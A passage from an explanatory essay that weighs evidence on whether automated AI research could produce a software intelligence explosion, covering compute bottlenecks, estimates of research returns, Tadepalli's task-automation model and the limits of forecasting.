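| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 330-fold |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from changes in the relative price of labor and computing at AI companies. Tadepalli reports two estimates from their work, which are at opposite ends of this table. They got 2.58 when they counted all research compute as the input, and −0.10 when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest current models. A negative elasticity makes no sense here, but with a standard error of 0.18 the result is consistent with zero.

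The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. As the largest models grow, a given stock of chips can run fewer full-scale experiments but just as many small ones. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to think full scale matters, since an innovation that looks minor in a small test may be very valuable in a large one. Yet by testing models of several sizes, all under 30 million parameters, and comparing the slopes, they detected that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Small experiments can therefore reveal some gains that depend on scale, at least when researchers know which algorithms to compare.

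If the stock of chips were fixed, the shortage of computing for experiments would also stop getting steadily worse. Much of the past shortage arose because companies kept making their largest models larger. If training compute stopped growing, the number of full-scale experiments that the chips could run would stop falling. Algorithms that trained equally good models with less computing would allow more experiments, provided that the results carried over to the best models. But a thousand times as many researchers might still not be able to make good use of the experiments available.

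Forethought's interviews offer some evidence against the idea that research needs computing and researchers in fixed proportions. The researchers interviewed expected that having a tenth of the computing would slow them down by 40%, whereas fixed proportions would imply 90%. But they were imagining less computing for the same number of people, and applying their answers to a thousand times as many researchers is a large extrapolation.

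Cunningham and colleagues consider Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and doubt that anyone knows the right formula, because it depends on how much a more intelligent researcher can learn from each experiment. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing and compare the teams' progress. An easier method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. Until companies publish such results, the shortage of experiments is a strong reason to doubt the most extreme speed-ups, but it doesn't rule out a software explosion.

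### If chips, spending or all compute stopped growing

Whitfill and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how each kind of slowdown would affect the time-horizon trend. The table assumes that all research compute has grown as fast as training compute, and starts from METR's doubling time for 2019 to 2025. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year.

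| Scenario | Growth in compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | From 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend continues | 4.2-fold | 196 days | 3.7 years |
| Chips stop getting faster | 3.0-fold | 258 days | 4.9 years |
| Spending levels off | 1.5-fold | 690 days | 13 years |
| Compute stops growing | none | keeps lengthening | practically never |

The end of transistor scaling would do less damage than the second row suggests, because better designs and simpler number formats would still make chips faster for a while. It would rule out Solomonoff's and Moravec's chip-driven singularity and delay Kurzweil's dates for cheap brain-scale hardware. Forecasts based on capability trends would be delayed by about a year. A software explosion would not depend on transistor scaling. A full-stack explosion could continue by making more chips of the same kind, but an AI-technology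 explosion would have less room to grow.

A leveling-off of spending would be much worse for the trend and is a more immediate risk. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash their businesses generate in the third quarter of that year. They can borrow to cover the difference, but they can't keep increasing their borrowing forever. Local opposition could also slow construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 data center projects canceled in the United States in the first three months of 2026. If spending stayed flat, cheaper chips would still add computing power, but a forecast that extended the old trend would be off by about a decade on the last milestone in the table.

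Flat spending would affect a software explosion mainly by delaying the point at which AI can do all the research, because fast-growing compute has helped AI progress toward that point. A spending slump in 2030 would make little difference to a forecast that AI will reach it in 2028, but might add many years to a forecast of 2035.

If compute stopped growing, forecasts that extend past trends would fail. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms would keep improving but ever more slowly, and the next five years would bring only about as much progress as eight to ten months did before. Companies could partly offset the slowdown, but only once, by moving chips from serving customers to research. If the returns ratio r is below 1, any speed-up from AI research would fade as well. The only forecast of continued rapid progress that could still hold is a software explosion, which would require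 AI that could already do nearly all the research, an r above 1, and researchers who could make progress without ever more computing for experiments.

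## Whether research returns can sustain acceleration

A software explosion requires a returns ratio r above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. AI systems don't yet do all the research, so nobody can directly observe the feedback loop between AI and AI research. Forecasters estimate r from what human researchers have achieved.

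### Moore's law as evidence for both sides

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a typical researcher's pay, so that a rise in salaries doesn't count as a rise in effort. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so each one contributed about an eighteenth as much. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in productivity at about 6.8% a year.

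Thorstad uses this result as his main evidence that AI research will face diminishing returns. Chip companies kept Moore's law going only by using ever more labor and capital, an increase he considers unsustainable.

Proponents of an explosion compare doublings in the same record. Density doubled every two years for 43 years, which makes 21.5 doublings, while the number of researchers rose eighteen-fold, or 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, an r of about 5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites similar values of r for the price of computing, about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, but says both may be somewhat too high.

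The two readings are compatible because, as Bloom and colleagues explain, research effort rose fast enough to offset the fall in productivity and keep growth exponential. At an r of 5, each doubling of density raised the effort needed for the next one by only about 15%. If chips had supplied the research labor in proportion to their density, that labor would have doubled each time. The eighteen-fold fall in productivity is therefore a strong argument against expecting a fixed number of people to sustain Moore's law, but a weak argument against a feedback loop in which chips do the research.

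Returns to research vary widely between fields, so AI software may not have an r of 5 as well. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies an r of only about 0.32.

The measure of research effort is also open to doubt. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyzed the data on the US economy and found that the number of researchers and productivity had risen together very closely. As a result, 67 years of data gave only about as much information as three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder ideas. They couldn't rule out, at the usual significance level, that the number of researchers had no effect. They think a similar criticism applies to the other cases, and they cite earlier critics who found the Moore's law result especially sensitive to who is counted as a researcher.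 If the count is wrong, the eighteen-fold fall and the r of 5 are wrong too.

### Whether AI researchers would escape diminishing returns

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish live near the surface and bite easily, and the later ones are warier and live deeper. He argues that this is a fact about the pond, which a better angler doesn't change. He allows one exception, for the part of the decline in human productivity that comes from researchers having to learn more and more before they can contribute. AI systems are good at absorbing large bodies of knowledge, so to that extent r could be higher for AI researchers than it has been for people.

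Forethought accepts that ideas will get harder for AI to find, but argues that a growing AI workforce could keep up. In its toy model, one AI researcher needs two months to double software efficiency, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes one and a half times as much work, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and the equation reaches infinity after eight months.

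Thorstad adds that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. But the AI workforce also compounds, and after ten doublings of efficiency the same chips can run about a thousand times as many researchers. The next doubling takes only four times as much work as the first if r is 5, but about 5,800 times as much if r is 0.8, in which case even the larger workforce would take longer to complete it. Compounding therefore supports Thorstad's argument only if r is below 1.

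His argument is stronger as a warning that r won't stay constant. Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed stock of chips can support only so much intelligence, but doubts that this limit lies just above human level. Humans were the first species on Earth able to do science, and being first doesn't suggest that they are close to the best possible. Developers will also probably train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood. These points suggest some room for improvement, but they don't show how r changes as AI approaches the limit.

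### Published estimates of r

The most detailed estimate comes from computer chess. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of the open-source program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They treated each gain of about 99 Elo points as equivalent to halving the computing needed for the same strength. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on Stockfish's testing platform.

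The simplest way to estimate r is to divide one growth rate by the other. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4. This method works only if both quantities are growing at steady exponential rates, and in chess they weren't. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted Jones's equation to the whole record, allowing for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began evaluating positions with a neural network. The values that made the observed record most likely gave an r of about 0.83. The simpler method had overestimated r by a factor of almost three, putting it above 1 instead of below.

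Other fields have much thinner records. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues knew only that the efficiency of image recognition had doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. They measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field. They started with a very wide range of possible values, narrowed it using this one efficiency trend, and got a median of 1.44, almost the same as the shortcut's 1.45. With only a single average, they couldn't detect the kind of error they found using the detailed chess record.

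Tadepalli collects these and other estimates, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI. The last column below shows what each estimate would imply if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. It assumes that r stays constant, that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and that researchers don't duplicate one another's work. If r were 1, ten doublings would take five years.

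| Field | Source | r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 10.3 years |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 3.1 years |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.9 years |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 2.3 years |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.7 years |

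Language models are the most relevant field and the only one whose range lies entirely above 1. Chess has the best data, but a chess program is small and specialized, so the lower value for chess may be weak evidence about AI research. All the computer vision ranges include 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which they give as 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They conclude that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but describe the data as limited and the models as stylized. Their conclusion isn't fully independent of Forethought's, since Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson helped write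 both papers.

Forethought's best guess for r is 1 to 4, which involves a good deal of judgment. It starts from estimates like those in the table and raises them to account for improvements made after a model's main training and for new abilities that don't show up as savings in computing. The estimates largely miss both kinds of progress, and each might double r. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more chips for experiments, while an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would not. That adjustment alone could move r from above 1 to below it.

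### Bottlenecks and the share of tasks AI can do

A high r may not sustain acceleration if AI can't do some part of the research. In Thorstad's example, a process can become at most ten times faster if a tenth of it can't speed up. He suspects some components of AI software have little room left for improvement, since computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for decades.

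The limit of ten holds only while the slow part remains a tenth of the work. If AI learns to do half of what remains, the limit rises to twenty. Chan and colleagues reply that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. They cite a model by Davidson and others in which an explosion occurs when AI automates research on both software and hardware. They acknowledge that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks will slow the rest.

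In Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, whether an explosion happens depends partly on the speed of automation. In Jones's model, enough mediocre researchers can always replace an excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can't do, however many copies a company runs.

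The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. As the level of AI technology, A, rises, AI improves in two ways:

share of tasks that only people can do = A^(−μ)

AI research output per unit of computing = cA^η

The first equation describes capability and the second efficiency. Each time A doubles, the human-only share shrinks by a factor of 2^μ, and the AI labor the chips supply grows by a factor of 2^η. The constant c sets the starting level of efficiency.

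Research then has two ceilings. The first is the combined labor of people and AI, which only better efficiency can raise. The second is the research that would get done if AI labor were unlimited and people spent all their time on the tasks that AI can't do. If H is the share of tasks that only people can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the second ceiling is H^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people would achieve without AI.

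| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

Thorstad's example is the entry for 90% with σ = 0, where tasks can't substitute for one another at all. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, which makes bottlenecks much less restrictive. He takes that value from an Epoch AI model of automation and says nobody has estimated σ for AI research.

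If efficiency improves without capability, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply while everyone waits for the people. If capability improves without efficiency, the same amount of AI labor has to cover more tasks. Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns ratio, with λ for duplicated effort and β for the growing difficulty of ideas, as in Jones's equation:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

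Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1, and in the long run the lower one governs the pace.

### Why capability comes out at 3.45

Tadepalli's estimate of capability returns depends on how quickly the human-only share is shrinking, which he calculates from METR's time horizon and the lengths of METR's tasks. Above four hours, about 40% of the working hours in tasks longer than a given length are in tasks more than twice that length. If AI research follows the same pattern, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

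He then keeps only the 46% of time-horizon growth that he attributes to software, since the model holds chips fixed. The human-only share shrinks at a rate equal to k, which describes the distribution of task lengths, times this software share s and the growth rate of the time horizon, g. Dividing by 1 − σ and by the growth rate of research staff, G, gives

capability returns = k × s × g / ((1 − σ) × G) = 1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

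On this estimate, doubling all the research done so far would raise the ceiling set by human-only tasks about elevenfold. The ceiling only needs to double to keep progress from slowing.

The weakest input is the k value of 1.31, which comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli fits the pattern to tasks longer than one hour instead, k falls to 0.52, which would lower capability returns to about 1.4. METR also chose its tasks to test AI systems, not to represent how AI researchers spend their time. Tadepalli finds similar or higher values of k in two other collections of tasks, but neither represents AI research.

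Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The rest of the work fell from 99% to 74% in those five months. Combined with Tadepalli's other inputs, that pace implies capability returns of about 0.95, not 3.45. Anthropic's measure may understate progress because it counts only the work that staff hand over, not everything AI could do. It also covers an early stage of automation, when the human-only share may shrink more slowly than Tadepalli's formula assumes. Still, this rough check gives some reason to doubt that capability returns have as much margin as his central estimate suggests.

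### Why efficiency comes out near 1

Efficiency returns are simpler to calculate, since they equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth. He gives half the weight to the first, because it measures the computing needed to run a model, and a sixth to each of the others. The table shows the efficiency returns each estimate would imply by itself.

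| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training a language model to a fixed accuracy | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 1.07, so close to 1 that small choices change the answer. Leaving out the last row and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise it to 1.26. Counting experimental computing as a research input alongside staff, as one of Ho and Whitfill's calculations does, would lower it to 0.80. The estimate also relies on dividing growth rates, the shortcut that went wrong in chess.

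The last row is an outlier because it leaves out methods like the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If the stock of chips were fixed and only the gains that don't depend on scale continued, efficiency returns would be far too low for an explosion, however good AI became at research.

### What 49% means

Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing every input at random from a range of plausible values each time. Efficiency returns had a median of 1.07 and a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Capability returns had a median of 2.01, lower than the central estimate, and a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both were above 1 in 49% of the draws, capability alone in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck in his model.

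The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of a software explosion. He says the data from past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability, even if the model is correct. The result is close to one half mainly because the central estimate of efficiency returns is close to 1. Weighting the four sources differently would change the result considerably.

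The model also leaves out factors that could make sustained acceleration less likely or more likely. It doesn't include computing for experiments, which could run short. In the model, an AI with much better judgment than any person about which ideas to pursue counts only as more efficient at that task. The model also doesn't cover full automation, because some tasks in it always remain for people.

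Even if r is above 1, progress may not accelerate dramatically. If efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability is no longer a constraint, each doubling of efficiency would take only about 4% less time than the one before, again assuming no duplicated work. After ten doublings, progress would be about 1.6 times as fast as at the start. Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration within a year and a half depends on the higher estimates of r.

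### Measurements that would narrow the range

Tadepalli also calculated that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion. Knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%, and the rest depends on how efficiency progress combines with them. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. This ranking covers only the model's inputs, so it can't show whether data on experiments would be more valuable.

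The best current estimate of efficiency progress comes from the prices of a small set of open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025, while the figure for staff growth begins in late 2022. AI companies could produce much better data by recording how much computing each new model needs to complete the same research tasks, and how much human and AI work went into the improvement. Efficiency and effort would then be measured over the same period, and more frequent records would allow the kind of analysis that Erdil and colleagues did for chess.

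Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers. Without that breakdown, anyone estimating r can mistake progress from having more chips for progress from researchers. They also ask for data on the share of research contributions that AI makes and on how much hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs slow the work. On AI capability, Anthropic has already sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated each. It published only the totals, and Tadepalli says he would have needed the individual ratings to use these tasks instead of his indirect estimate from time horizons.

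### Why a measurement taken now can't settle the question

Ord's warning that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth is singular follows from a simple calculation. Let f(A) be the speed of progress when capability is A. The time needed to go from the present level, A₀, to infinity is

∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this total is finite. The total depends on every level of capability still to come, but measurements cover only the levels AI has already passed. Much faster progress at a later level can offset a slow stretch, and progress that starts fast can slow down.

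The same problem affects forecasts of a finite gain. Suppose r starts at 1.26 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r stays constant, a thousandfold gain takes 2.9 years, as in the earlier table. If r falls to 0.83 after three doublings, the same gain takes about 5.5 years. The two paths are identical for the first 16 months, so measuring r during that time could not distinguish them.

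Ord adds that near the borderline, small differences in returns lead to completely different long-run behavior, and measurements of AI capability are rough. Estimates near the borderline, such as Tadepalli's 1.07, are therefore the least useful for forecasting. Ord would also look at whether returns are rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far companies can shorten each round of research.
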